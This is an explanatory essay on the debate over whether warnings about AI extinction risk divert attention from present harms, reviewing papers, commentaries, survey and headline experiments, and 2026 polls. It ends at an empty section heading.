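Jecker and colleagues reply that the people making these claims also speak from a particular social position. They quote a 2022 Time magazine description of the typical effective altruist as a white man in his twenties with a degree, living in North America or Europe. They add that in 2021 nearly three-quarters of the American science and engineering workforce were men and close to two-thirds were white. These workforce figures are weak evidence about longtermists because they cover all American scientists and engineers, including those who study biased algorithms.

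Jecker and colleagues ask why the group's membership should matter if its arguments are good. They answer that a narrow group may pass its biases on to the systems it builds, and that altruists who turn to distant threats leave today's disadvantaged people where they are, as Srinivasan had complained. Both answers are about what the group's influence may do, and neither shows that its estimate of the danger is wrong. A group of similar young men can reason correctly, but if they make a mistake, it is likely to be a premise that none of them thinks to question.

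The paper objects to one such premise on grounds of epistemic justice, which means fairness in whose knowledge counts and whose beliefs people treat as credible. Much longtermism rests on utilitarianism, the view that people should maximise well-being impartially, counting a stranger's interests as much as a sister's. Jecker and colleagues call this view characteristically Western. They contrast it with traditions that begin from a person's existing relationships, particularly ubuntu, an African ethic of solidarity that permits some partiality towards people living now.

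Suppose a village can use its savings to treat ten sick members or to remove a small danger to ten thousand descendants. A utilitarian multiplies the danger by ten thousand and compares the result with ten. Under the ubuntu view that Jecker and colleagues describe, the villagers may treat the sick first because each is one of their own, and it might even be wrong to sacrifice one member to help many.

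But the same tradition also gives the descendants a strong claim. The philosopher Kevin Behrens, whom the paper cites, says African thinkers tend to regard past, present and future generations as one family or community. Someone who thinks this way has good reason to fear extinction, which would end the family. Jecker and colleagues partly accept this, since they hope solidarity among the living will encourage solidarity between generations. Their objection therefore counts more against the longtermists' reasons for preventing extinction than against preventing it.

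*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, also from 2024, makes a related complaint on behalf of the global South. It rejects the idea that existential risk is the most important risk, but doesn't dismiss it, and mentions the misinformation campaigns Kenya suffered before large language models existed. It adds that the usual focus on immediate harms doesn't capture the South's problems adequately either.

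Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu have suggested that biomedical treatment might one day make people less biased towards what is near in time and place. Jecker and colleagues ask who would decide whose morals need treatment, and say the treatment would shut down disagreement without showing that longtermism was right. MacAskill compares longtermists to abolitionists and feminists, whom later generations thank. Jecker and colleagues respond that those movements fought injustices of their own day, and that people who never exist because of AI are not wronged.

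The last claim is philosophically defensible, but it applies only to people who don't yet exist. If an AI system killed everyone next year, it would wrong eight billion living people.

### Other dangers, benefits and present harms

Jecker and colleagues say that most discussions of existential risk from AI conspicuously leave out other existential risks. They give no count, and two of their own sources fit the claim poorly. The one-sentence statement of May 2023, which they quote, mentions pandemics and nuclear war, and the book by Bostrom and Ćirković from which they take their definition is about global catastrophes in general.

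Jecker and colleagues assume that these other dangers are at least as likely as AI to become existential. Ord, whose book *The Precipice* they quote, disagrees sharply. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at 1 in 10 from AI, and at about 1 in 1,000 each from nuclear war and climate change. His figures are personal judgements and could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, but Jecker and colleagues offer none. They also say that nobody can forecast this AI risk from past cases, the way astronomers can forecast asteroid impacts. If so, it's hard to see how they can rank it against the others.

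Antimicrobial resistance, in which bacteria and other microbes stop responding to drugs, is the hardest of their examples to defend. Dominik Koesling and Claudia Bozzaro, writing in the Intergenerational Justice Review, call a post-antibiotic era an existential threat to humanity. Resistant bacteria directly killed more than a million people in 2019, and losing antibiotics would make routine surgery dangerous. But humanity had no antibiotics before the twentieth century, and its population still grew. A million deaths a year is a strong reason to fund work on resistance, even if extinction is never mentioned. Anyone who thinks resistance must be called "existential" to get attention has accepted the ranking that Jecker and colleagues dislike.

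Jecker and colleagues argue more convincingly that the dangers overlap. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review, describes three routes from AI to global catastrophe: AI in warfare, AI that speeds up risky sciences such as biology, and the loss of control over a system with superhuman abilities. It links only loss of control directly to extinction, but the second route is also a pandemic risk. Screening orders for synthetic DNA protects people from dangerous pathogens whether or not AI helped to design them. Jecker and colleagues recommend policies like this, which reduce several risks at once.

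They borrow a formula from hazard analysis in which risk equals hazard times exposure times vulnerability. A good safety culture lowers the hazard, building in safety early lowers exposure, and preparing for crises lowers vulnerability. If each fell by half, the risk would fall to an eighth of its starting level, which makes the formula attractive when nobody knows that level. But it suits floods, which people living uphill can escape, better than a system that could reach everybody.

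Jecker and colleagues weigh the risk of catastrophe against what they call "X-Benefits". They think these benefits are at least as likely as catastrophe and warn that slowing AI would delay them. The AI system AlphaFold, for example, predicts the shapes of proteins, which helps researchers find drugs that bind to them. AI also helped scientists identify two antibiotics, halicin in 2020 and abaucin in 2023, that kill bacteria resistant to existing drugs.

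All three examples come from specialised systems, however, and the 2023 pause letter concerned only models more powerful than GPT-4. The paper acknowledges that a longtermist could allow narrow AI while halting advanced AI, but argues that in practice it may be impossible to tell which research is dangerous. That could be true of general models trained on biology, but it is not very plausible for the research behind halicin.

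They suspect that neglect of the benefits reflects a Western habit of expecting the worst. In a 2023 Ipsos poll in 31 countries, people were most nervous about AI in mainly English-speaking countries and least nervous in Japan, Korea and eastern Europe. Overall, 54% thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks and 52% were nervous about them, so some people must have held both views.

They discuss present harms: bias, invented information, the replacement of human artists, misinformation and the loss of privacy. Their most telling example is about missing data. The World Economic Forum reported in 2018 that an American household could generate a data point every six seconds. In Mozambique, where about 90% of people lacked internet access, the average household generated none. Developers who train a medical system on such data may unintentionally build one that works for patients in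 Ohio but not for those in Maputo.

This is what they mean by fairness in the transition to AI. They want people to share the risks and benefits fairly as societies come to depend on these systems, with special attention to groups that have already lost out. They don't say who should pay for the missing Mozambican data, or how much a company should spend on it before it may sell the product.

### Does existential risk divert attention?

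Jecker and colleagues state in their abstract that the headline-grabbing nature of existential risk diverts attention from immediate threats. They support this by arguing that frightening stories spread easily, but they don't measure the effect. They don't count articles, grants or hearings before and after the warnings about existential risk, or estimate how much attention present harms would have received without those warnings.

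The closest evidence is a 2023 survey in which Nature asked 1,600 scientists about AI in research. Sixty-nine per cent said AI tools could make researchers rely on patterns without understanding them, 58% said the results could entrench bias, and 55% said fraud would become easier. Jecker and colleagues cite the survey to show that non-existential harms trouble many people. If anything, it is evidence against the claim that extinction warnings divert attention from other harms, because it came out months after the warnings and most respondents were worried about bias. But a survey about AI in science is a poor test of that claim. Hoes and Gilardi later tested it directly with experiments in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025).

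The claim was also put more strongly outside the journal. In *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, a press release about the paper, the University of Washington says that technology leaders and "spotlight-seeking luminaries" are monopolising the global debate. Jecker and colleagues write in their blog post that the remedy is "not to direct our gaze to the distant future" but to work with people whom AI has left behind.

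A foundation with ten grants to give would divide them differently depending on which version it followed. The blog post suggests giving none to the distant future. The wide-angle lens allows some, perhaps two or three, and the paper's table recommends taking existential risk from AI seriously "without assuming longtermism is the best response". That position is reasonable, but it doesn't specify how many grants to give beyond ruling out none and all ten.

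### The commentaries and the reply

Tumilty (2024), in *A Sleight of Hand*, sides with Jecker and colleagues, arguing that longtermists make abstract, uncertain benefits outweigh concrete harms by weighing all future people against those alive now. Tumilty calls this "a nifty trick" because the result so often serves the status, power and profits of the people making the calculation. Tumilty also argues that talk of extinction makes AI look more capable than it is, while the concrete risks are inconvenient for companies that want to move quickly even if they cause damage.

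An uncertain benefit can, in principle, justifiably outweigh a definite harm. A vaccination campaign, for example, gives a million people sore arms to save perhaps a hundred who can't be identified in advance. The longtermist calculation is a problem because the future population is so large that almost any guess about probability favours future people. Tumilty calls this population infinite, but longtermists usually assume a finite one, so a low enough probability could still favour people alive now.

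Law, Syropoulos and Earp (2024) are more conciliatory in their commentary, *Artificial Intelligence, Existential Risk and Equity*. They open by quoting MacAskill's "Future people count" and the philosopher Émile Torres's remark that longtermism may be the most dangerous secular belief system in the world. They say that strong longtermism, taken to an extreme, could permit or even require people to neglect or harm large parts of humanity today for the sake of enough people later. Critics find this absurd and dangerous. Law and colleagues propose a "multigenerational bioethics" that weighs future risks together with present needs, gives social justice a central place and draws on several ethical traditions.

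Bioethicists already sometimes weigh the interests of people today against those of future people. A doctor who prescribes an antibiotic for a mild infection helps one patient a little and makes the drug slightly less useful to patients in thirty years. Debates on gene editing are partly about descendants who can't consent. In the antibiotic case, researchers can measure how resistance spreads and roughly compare the two interests. Multigenerational bioethics would need a similar way to compare interests for AI, and a promise to balance them doesn't provide one. Without it, a committee could adopt the approach unanimously and still disagree about every grant.

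Aorigele Bao and colleagues argue that the original paper overlooks the gap between existential risk's perceived dominance of the debate and the money and practical work it has attracted. They say it often serves only as a cautionary note. They want to use the attention it draws to get people interested in all of AI ethics, rather than complain about that attention.

If Bao and colleagues are right about the funding gap, the distraction argument is much weaker as a claim about money, because funders can't have moved money to a cause that never received it. Present harms might still lose time in hearings or space in newspapers. A supporter of work on extinction could also see the gap as a reason to ask for more funding.

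The Bletchley declaration, which mentions bias and privacy, is a rough precedent for their proposal. But people drawn in by warnings of extinction may lose interest when the discussion turns to mortgage software. If people later decide that the warnings were exaggerated, they may also stop trusting the rest of the programme.

*Stoking fears of AI X-Risk (while forgetting justice here and now)* (2024), a two-page reply by Jecker and colleagues, went online on 9 September. Its title is much closer to their blog post than to the wide-angle lens. Their original paper also contains the obvious objection to Bao and colleagues, that existential risk easily gets disproportionate weight, so people who borrow its appeal may add to the problem. The original paper offers less against Law and colleagues, because Jecker and colleagues had also looked for an ethics that joins the generations.

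The disagreement didn't stop people from working together. Jecker and colleagues planned to present a version of their paper at a May 2024 conference on existential threats in Budva, Montenegro. The special issue that the Center for the Study of Bioethics announced for the conference begins with an article on preventing existential risks by Peter Singer, Vojin Rakić, Vardit Ravitsky and Roger Crisp. Ravitsky also co-wrote *AI and the falling sky*, which names Singer as an effective altruist. The issue also includes an article by Nicholas Agar and Murilo Vilaça on "charismatic extinction threats".

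### Extinction and the duties of doctors

A year later, the main question became whether people who never exist can lose anything. Kellis and Torres (2025) addressed it that August in *How Might Health Care Think About the Ethics of Human Extinction?*, published in the AMA Journal of Ethics. They ask readers to imagine two worlds, one with 11 billion people and one with 10 billion. A catastrophe kills 10 billion people in each, leaving a billion survivors in the first world and none in the second. They then ask whether the second catastrophe is worse.

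They separate Going Extinct, the process in which people die, from Being Extinct, the state that follows. On an equivalence view, only the process matters, so the two catastrophes are equally bad. On this view, nothing bad would happen if humanity ended because everybody freely chose to have no children. On a further-loss view, the second catastrophe is far worse, because it also prevents all the happiness, art and science that later generations would have had. Longtermism is one such view. Jecker and colleagues came close to the equivalence view when they denied that AI could wrong people by preventing their existence.

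The two views can lead a health ministry to opposite choices. Suppose it can afford only one of two programmes. The first lowers the chance of a pandemic that would kill 4 billion people by 1 in 1,000, which saves 4 million lives on average. The second lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 10,000, which saves an average of 800,000 of the 8 billion people now alive. On the equivalence view, the first programme is five times as good. If extinction would also prevent 100 trillion future lives, a further-loss theorist would add 10 billion to the second programme's total and easily choose it.

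Kellis and Torres also argue that, on an equivalence view, health workers should provide contraception even if the human population is falling towards zero. A further-loss theorist might want to restrict contraception if falling birth rates threatened the species. Medicine's usual goals, such as patients' health and autonomy, fit the equivalence view well, but some definitions of health don't, including the philosopher Alex Broadbent's, which refers to the survival and reproduction of the species.

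They also say many people might think longtermism implies that a large part of the health workforce should stop treating patients and work on humanity's distant future. This inference is hasty, because few nurses know how to make AI safer, and a society that had closed its hospitals would be poorly prepared for the next pandemic. A longtermist could consistently want some epidemiologists to change jobs and nearly all other health workers to stay in theirs.

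They discuss what they describe as Ord's recommendation to spend 1% of the world's economic output on existential risk. That came to about $1 trillion in 2023. Spent every year, they say, this would more than pay to end hunger and extreme poverty and provide clean water in 140 countries. They argue that the world could fund both these goals and work on existential risk by redirecting part of what it spends on the military (2.3% of output) and travel (9.1%). But most travel spending is by households and businesses, so governments can't reallocate it. Military spending does come from public budgets, though defence ministries rarely volunteer cuts.

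Their own position is moderate. They doubt that Being Extinct would be bad in itself, but think that Going Extinct would probably be violent and involuntary, and that health professionals should therefore do more to prevent it. Doctors could describe the biological ways humanity might die out, and Kellis proposes a specialty called "extinction medicine". Members of International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, which won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1985, set a precedent by campaigning against nuclear weapons while continuing to see patients.

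AI fits Kellis and Torres's framework less neatly than nuclear war does. They define extinction as humanity ending forever without leaving any successors. If machines killed everyone and then built a civilisation, whether this counted as extinction would depend on whether the machines were our successors. Kellis and Torres mention a "pro-extinctionist" position, whose supporters include technologists who welcome such a replacement, but leave it aside. In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Canadian Journal of Bioethics, 2025), Torres asks whether that outcome would be so bad.

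The 2026 paper *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* extends the charge of misplaced concern to AI ethics as a whole, arguing that ethicists treat too many developments as pressing moral problems. Portable cameras, drones and wearable devices all caused privacy panics that faded as people got used to them, and some fears about AI may fade too. Other problems are real but not new. Blackmail with a faked video, for example, is a form of blackmail, and people don't need an ethicist to explain why it's wrong.

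Lost privacy and misinformation, two of the harms that Jecker and colleagues don't want neglected, are open to this criticism. It is fair advice for philosophers looking for a puzzle. But the victims of faked videos need police, lawyers and takedown rules, which cost money even if the ethics are simple. People can also get used to surveillance because they have given up, so a fading panic doesn't prove that the worry was mistaken.

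### Facts, values and emphasis

Much of the exchange concerns emphasis. Jecker and colleagues, Law and colleagues, Bao and colleagues, and Kellis and Torres all accept that both existential risk and present needs deserve some attention, but they disagree about which to mention first and how much to stress each. The remaining disagreements are harder to settle, for different reasons.

| Question | Kind of disagreement | What would help to settle it |
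|---|---|---|
| Is AI a likelier cause of extinction than nuclear war or climate change? | Fact | Better forecasts, though no past cases exist |
| Has talk of extinction reduced attention to present harms? | Fact | Counts over time, and experiments |
| Has money followed the attention that existential risk receives? | Fact | Budgets |
| Is it a loss if future people never exist? | Value | Moral argument |
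| May people favour the living, or their own community? | Value | Moral argument |
| Should a journal or a summit lead with extinction or with present harms? | Emphasis, if both get covered | Agreement on how to divide time and space |

The disagreement over values matters most when the probability of extinction is low. If AI has a 1 in 10 chance of causing extinction, the expected loss among people alive today is 800 million lives. At 600,000 deaths a year, malaria would take more than 1,300 years to kill as many. Tumilty would then have as much reason as MacAskill to worry about AI, even without counting future people.

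If the chance that AI kills everyone is 1 in a million, the expected loss is 8,000 lives, about as many as malaria kills in five days. Only someone who gives weight to future generations would then have much reason to put AI ahead of malaria. Jecker and colleagues devote far more of their paper to who holds longtermist values than to how likely the catastrophe is, but the probability might settle whether AI should come first for people on both sides.

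## Tests of whether AI warnings lower concern about other problems, 2023–2026

Surveys and experiments can partly show whether warnings about AI make people care less about other problems. Researchers first asked this question about AI in 2023, but the theory comes from earlier work on news coverage and concern about climate change.

### Limited room on the public agenda

In *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction* (1992), the communication researcher Zhu argued that public attention is zero-sum. An American network newscast ran about 22 minutes without advertisements, enough for 12 to 15 stories, and the front page of the New York Times held about eight. Cable channels had added many hours of news, but Zhu saw little evidence that they had added new issues. People named no more than four or five important problems on average, even when surveys let them name as many as they liked.

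Zhu also drew on the sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk's idea that people attend first to problems that affect them directly, and only then have "surplus compassion" for other problems. For most people in rich countries, concern about malaria depends on surplus compassion. If that is right, a worker who fears that AI will take her job may have less concern to spare for malaria than one who has only read about AI causing human extinction.

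In Zhu's model, the change in the share of people who name an issue as the country's most important problem is

ΔP = b × M × Q − c × N × P

Here P is the share of people who named the issue last week, and Q is the share who named something else. M is last week's coverage of the issue, N is last week's coverage of its rivals, and b and c measure how strongly people respond. Suppose 10% of people name AI, newspapers print 5 stories on AI and 45 on everything else, and b and c are both 0.002. AI's share gains and loses 0.9 points, so it stays at 10%. If editors replace 5 of the other stories with stories on AI, its share gains 1.8 points and loses 0.8, so it rises to 11%.

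Each person in the model names only one problem, so the extra point has to come from other issues. The same displacement occurs in any poll that allows only one answer. A parent who starts to worry about AI and still worries just as much about hospitals can name only one of them.

Zhu tested the model on the federal budget deficit, the Persian Gulf conflict and the recession, using 48 weeks of news and polls from 1990 and 1991. He found that some issues took attention from each other, while in other pairs only one issue took attention from the other. Peng and Zhu (2022), in *Competition, Cooperation, and Coexistence*, analysed Gallup's "most important problem" polls from 1958 to 2020 and concluded that American public issues mainly compete. Issues involving material values were more likely to compete, while issues involving postmaterialist values, such as self-expression, were more likely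 to rise together. Job losses from AI are probably a material issue and biased algorithms a postmaterialist one, so AI may not behave like a single issue.

### Covid-19 and the finite pool of worry

In 1997 the psychologist Elke Weber applied a similar idea to emotion. According to her "finite pool of worry" hypothesis, people can only worry so much, so when one threat frightens them more, others frighten them less. Concern about climate change fell during the recession that began in 2008, as the hypothesis predicts. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* describes a rival hypothesis, affect generalisation, which predicts that worry spreads from one threat to another, so someone whose house has just been burgled may also start checking the smoke alarm.

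Covid-19 allowed researchers to compare concern about climate change before and after a new worry appeared, since almost nobody had worried about the virus in 2019. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19*, surveyed 1,858 people in the United Kingdom in April 2019 and again in June 2020, after three months of lockdown. On three of four measures, people considered climate change as serious as before. On the fourth, its seriousness for "you and your family", their rating fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. They had also become very slightly more convinced that climate change was real. In 2020, 55% thought climate change was a bigger threat to the world's future than Covid-19, and 33% thought the opposite.

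But people talked about climate change much less after the pandemic began. Evensen and colleagues searched about 124 million British tweets and found that the share containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145% in the year to February 2020 to 0.064% in the following six months, a drop of 56%. Spisak, State and colleagues (2022), in *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change*, found a larger fall on Facebook in the United States. Links about climate change made up 0.25% of links shared on a typical day before late March 2020, and only 0.05% afterwards. The number of climate links also fell, so the increase in posts about the pandemic does not fully explain the smaller share. The share recovered briefly that autumn, when wildfires burned across the western states.

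Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, measured attention and worry together in the United States, Italy and China. As people paid more attention to Covid-19, they paid less to climate change, but their worry about climate change did not fall. An early poster on the project, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (2020), used about 20,000 survey responses, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles, and reported that people who became more worried about Covid-19 also tended to become more worried about climate change. Weber was a co-author, and the results gave little support to her own hypothesis.

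Other evidence is more favourable to the idea that a new worry reduces concern about other problems. Researchers who studied tweets about climate change from 2019 to 2021 found less fear and anger in them as Covid-19 cases rose. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of research on young people, calls the evidence mixed. Spisak and colleagues distrust climate surveys because people may say they are worried to make a good impression. Evensen and colleagues admit that school strikes and Australian wildfires between their two surveys might have raised concern about the climate while the pandemic lowered it.

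The pandemic was a severe test, however. If closed schools and daily death counts barely reduced worry about climate change, a few articles about superintelligence are unlikely to reduce it much. Less familiar problems may be more vulnerable. Evensen and colleagues suggest that climate change had become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry. Antimicrobial resistance clearly has not. The fall in attention also matters for the distraction argument, because editors and campaigners compete for attention, and a problem can lose its place in the news while people still privately worry about it.

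### Grunewald's indicators

In 2023, Erich Grunewald looked for evidence that warnings about AI draw concern away from other problems, because he had noticed people on both sides making confident claims about this without checking. He examined policy, Google searches, Twitter followers and grants, and considered a parallel with environmentalism. Grunewald works in AI governance and says he is closer to the people who fear extinction from AI than to their critics.

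Grunewald counted bills that members of the US Congress had introduced since June 2023 on subjects such as workers' rights, deepfakes and election interference. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, called President Biden's executive order on AI "quite comprehensive". Grunewald considered the Bletchley summit weak evidence that warnings about extinction do distract from other problems, since three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with matters related to extinction.

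Grunewald's search data are more informative because he tried to separate interest in extinction from interest in AI generally. ChatGPT increased searches for almost every AI topic, so a rise in searches for algorithmic bias would be weak evidence that interest in extinction had caused it. Grunewald used a statistical model that held general interest in AI constant and estimated how searches for other topics changed when interest in existential risk rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much a series usually varies. For most topics, he couldn't distinguish the effect from zero. Searches for the linguist Emily Bender, a prominent critic, rose by 0.4 standard deviations and those for the Algorithmic Justice League by 0.3, while searches for copyright fell by 0.3.

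He mentions copyright as a possible exception, but his results contain another. Searches for "AI ethics" fell by 0.1, and the margin of error (0.02 to 0.24) excludes zero. The effect is small, but this was the term closest to what the critics said was losing attention. Searches for Bender may have risen because journalists writing about extinction often quoted her as an opponent, and readers might have looked her up without learning more about the harms she studies.

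The copyright result shows why a rising trend can't rule out displacement. Searches for copyright were 1.3 standard deviations higher after the spring of 2023 than in the months before, but the model suggests they would have been even higher without interest in extinction. This inference assumes that nothing else affected both kinds of search. For instance, a lawsuit by novelists against OpenAI could raise searches for copyright in a week with little news about extinction, which would wrongly appear in the model as competition between the two topics. Grunewald acknowledges that such factors probably exist and calls the evidence weak.

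The other indicators have no such adjustment. Critics of AI companies gained Twitter followers faster during and after the extinction warnings than before, but ChatGPT could have caused that by itself. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, which raised its annual support from about $114,000 to $443,000. Annual support for DAIR, Gebru's institute, rose from about $333,000 to $550,000. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on current harms but did not specify a period.

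These grants refute the claim that funders had abandoned AI ethics. But a foundation may take many months to approve a grant, so Ford may have been considering its August payments before the extinction statement in May. Grunewald says his data make the worst and most immediate losses implausible but leave moderate or later ones possible.

Some defenders of work on AI extinction risk ask why nobody says that climate change distracts from overfishing. Grunewald doubts that the comparison supports their case. Many AI researchers care about bias but dismiss extinction risk, while few environmentalists care about present damage but dismiss future warming, so he expects more complaints about distraction in AI. He also points out that air pollution contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide, and that its decline in richer countries doesn't prove that climate campaigns didn't distract from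 it. He came to think that the argument about distraction was itself a distraction, because people who agreed about the size of the risks would have little left to dispute.

### Three experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the claim with experiments, which avoid much of Grunewald's difficulty. They assigned people to groups at random, so the control group shows roughly what the others would have thought without the headlines. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. All 10,800 came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

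Each participant in the treatment groups read five headlines with their opening lines. One group read about existential threats, another about immediate harms and a third about the benefits of AI, while the control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that a difference in tone would not explain the results.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first study, they rated how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, each outcome. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question mixed several things, so in the second study they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be. The third study used all three questions.

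The existential headlines worked as expected on existential risk. They raised its capability rating by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. For the distraction argument, their effect on ratings of immediate harms matters more:

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change after existential headlines | p-value | p-value after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
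| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 | below 0.005 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | below 0.005 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as evidence of an effect. The correction is necessary because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and about three or four of that many tests would fall below 0.05 by chance.

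Six of the seven changes are increases, though only one remains significant after correction. The one decrease, in the second study, supports the critics. People who had read about existential threats thought immediate harms would matter less, by almost half a point out of ten. The corrected p-value of 0.051 just misses the usual threshold and should be treated much like 0.049, but the effect did not reappear in the third study.

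The third study's results are hard to reconcile with a fall of more than about 0.2 points in any of its ten-point ratings. The published p-values imply a margin of error of a little under 0.3 points either way on each rating. Five headlines might still cause a smaller fall, but that would hardly be the kind of diversion that Nature and Gebru described.

Participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read. They rated the impact of both about equally, which is surprising because an existential harm would be a catastrophe for humanity. Perhaps people who find a scenario far-fetched don't give it a 10 for impact even when asked to suppose it has happened.

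The paper's title states that existential risk narratives "do not distract". Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she said that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones. Her wording fits the evidence better, because participants read five headlines once, whereas newspaper readers had seen such warnings for a year. The control group had lived through that year too, so the experiments measured the effect of a few more warnings on people who had already heard many. Any change in priorities caused by the 2023 coverage would have been present in every group, so comparing the groups could not reveal it.

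The scales also did not make participants choose between risks. They could rate biased hiring and human extinction at 9 each, but a minister with time for only one meeting has to choose which campaigners to see. The four effects that Swoboda and colleagues examined also work through investors, executives and legislators, and a survey of the public provides little evidence of how those people behave. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for criticising AI hype, made a similar distinction between individual opinions and the coalitions that influence policy. He thought neither had suffered. After the paper appeared, he said he had been wrong about the distraction argument, though he had changed his mind more than a year earlier.

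### Substitutes or complements

In economics, two goods are substitutes if buying more of one leads people to buy less of the other, as with tea and coffee, and complements if buying more of one leads people to want more of the other, as with printers and ink. According to the distraction argument, fears about AI are substitutes. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply that revealing one danger makes people more aware of similar ones, which would make these fears complements. For instance, someone who hears that engineers can't control a powerful system may also begin to doubt the software that assesses her mortgage.

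The first headline experiment supports this reply, since existential warnings raised the rating of immediate harms by 0.18 points. The later experiments support it only weakly. A poster by Sisco and colleagues reports that during the pandemic, tweets and news about the economy and unemployment increased along with attention to Covid-19, while climate change and terrorism lost attention. A new threat may therefore draw attention to problems that people connect with it and away from others. If concern about AI works the same way, extinction warnings could help campaigners against biased algorithms and hurt people working on malaria.

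But closely related subjects can also compete. Jang and Park, in *Redirecting the Focus of the Agenda*, analysed tweets, blogs and online news from the four months after the Sewol ferry sank off South Korea in 2014, killing more than 300 people. The public blamed several targets, including the government, and as attention to one grew, attention to another shrank. This resembles the critics' fear that people who discuss what a future machine might do will stop asking what its makers are doing now. Readers could become angrier about AI in general and still pay less attention to a company that sold a faulty product.

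A remedy for one AI problem may help with another without the reverse being true. People who want to halt the development of more powerful AI say a halt would also give societies time to deal with job losses and surveillance. They don't expect fixing immediate harms to reduce the risk of extinction, since a company could repair its biased hiring software and continue building a system that might kill everyone. Hoes and Gilardi don't report whether headlines about immediate harms lowered concern about extinction, though their study design would allow them to test it.

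### Which warnings move people to act

Campaigners have instead tested which kind of warning gets people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, who wrote *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), wanted more public pressure for AI regulation and suspected that talking about extinction was a poor way to get it. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

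The study used maximum difference scaling. Each respondent saw four messages at a time and chose the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Respondents made 15 of these choices and saw each message about three times on average, which allowed the researchers to calculate a score for every theme. Jobs ranked first, children second and existential risk last. According to the abstract, existential risk was the weakest theme "across all demographics", but in the paper's results it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

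Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to connect an AI takeover with anything in their own lives. They admit that nobody has tested these explanations for AI. They also found that Google searches for "AI extinction" remained rare even after the pause letter and the Bletchley summit, whereas searches for "AI suicide" rose sharply in August 2025, when newspapers reported the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot. Searches for "AI regulation" rose at the same time.

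These results suggest that extinction warnings compete only weakly for public attention. If people would rather act on jobs and children, a newspaper story about extinction probably takes little effort away from campaigns about either. But the method always ranks one theme last, even if all six persuade people, and nobody in the test signed anything. The test also compared the 18 AI messages only with each other, and a message about closing a hospital might have beaten them all.

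The researchers are not neutral, since they work for organisations that campaign on AI or advise campaigns, and they say that early warnings of mortal danger moved them. Their finding is more credible because it goes against the message that moved them, although it also supports the strategy they recommend. They want campaigners to start with everyday harms and press for general remedies such as safety testing, outside audits and legal liability, which could later apply to catastrophic risks. They cite the precedent of environmental policy, where separate worries about air, wildlife and energy grew into a single cause. They concede that a campaign about chatbots and children might achieve only an age limit.

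### AI beside living costs, health care and climate

By 2026 pollsters were regularly asking about AI alongside older political issues. Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), published in October, gives the share of registered American voters who called each of 16 issues very important to their vote in the congressional elections. Four of them bear on this dispute:

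| Issue | All voters | Supporters of Republican candidates | Supporters of Democratic candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| The economy | 84% | 82% | 88% |
| Health care | 68% | 53% | 82% |
| Artificial intelligence | 44% | 34% | 54% |
| Environment and climate policy | 41% | 15% | 66% |

In Pew's survey, AI ranks slightly above climate policy, but only because so few Republican supporters consider climate important. Democratic supporters are more likely than Republican supporters to care about AI, and also about health care and climate. This is weak evidence against the idea that concern about AI reduces concern about other problems. If people had a fixed amount of concern, one might expect the group more concerned about AI to be less concerned about other issues. The evidence is weak because the two groups differ in many other ways and Pew let people call every issue very important.

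*Nine things on US voters' minds in midterm elections* (2026) reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 48% of voters chose the cost of living as their top issue, 26% chose democratic norms and 13% chose immigration, leaving 13% for everything else. Yet in the same poll, 42% said limiting the construction of AI data centres was very important or the most important issue. Some of them may be worried about electricity bills, which would make their concern about AI partly a concern about the cost of living. Pew found that 61% of voters disliked political leaders who supported data centres in their area.

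Concern about health care also rose while AI was constantly in the news. In a December 2025 survey described in AP's *These are Americans’ biggest priorities for the government in 2026* (2025), people could name up to five problems for the government to work on. About four in ten named health care, up from a third a year earlier. The Trump administration had cut spending on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for poor people, and decided to end subsidies that kept other insurance affordable. Attention to AI didn't prevent the increase in concern, but it might have made it smaller, which a poll can't show. Americans' concern about their own health care is also weak evidence about their support for global health, where the patients live in other countries.

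### The missing test

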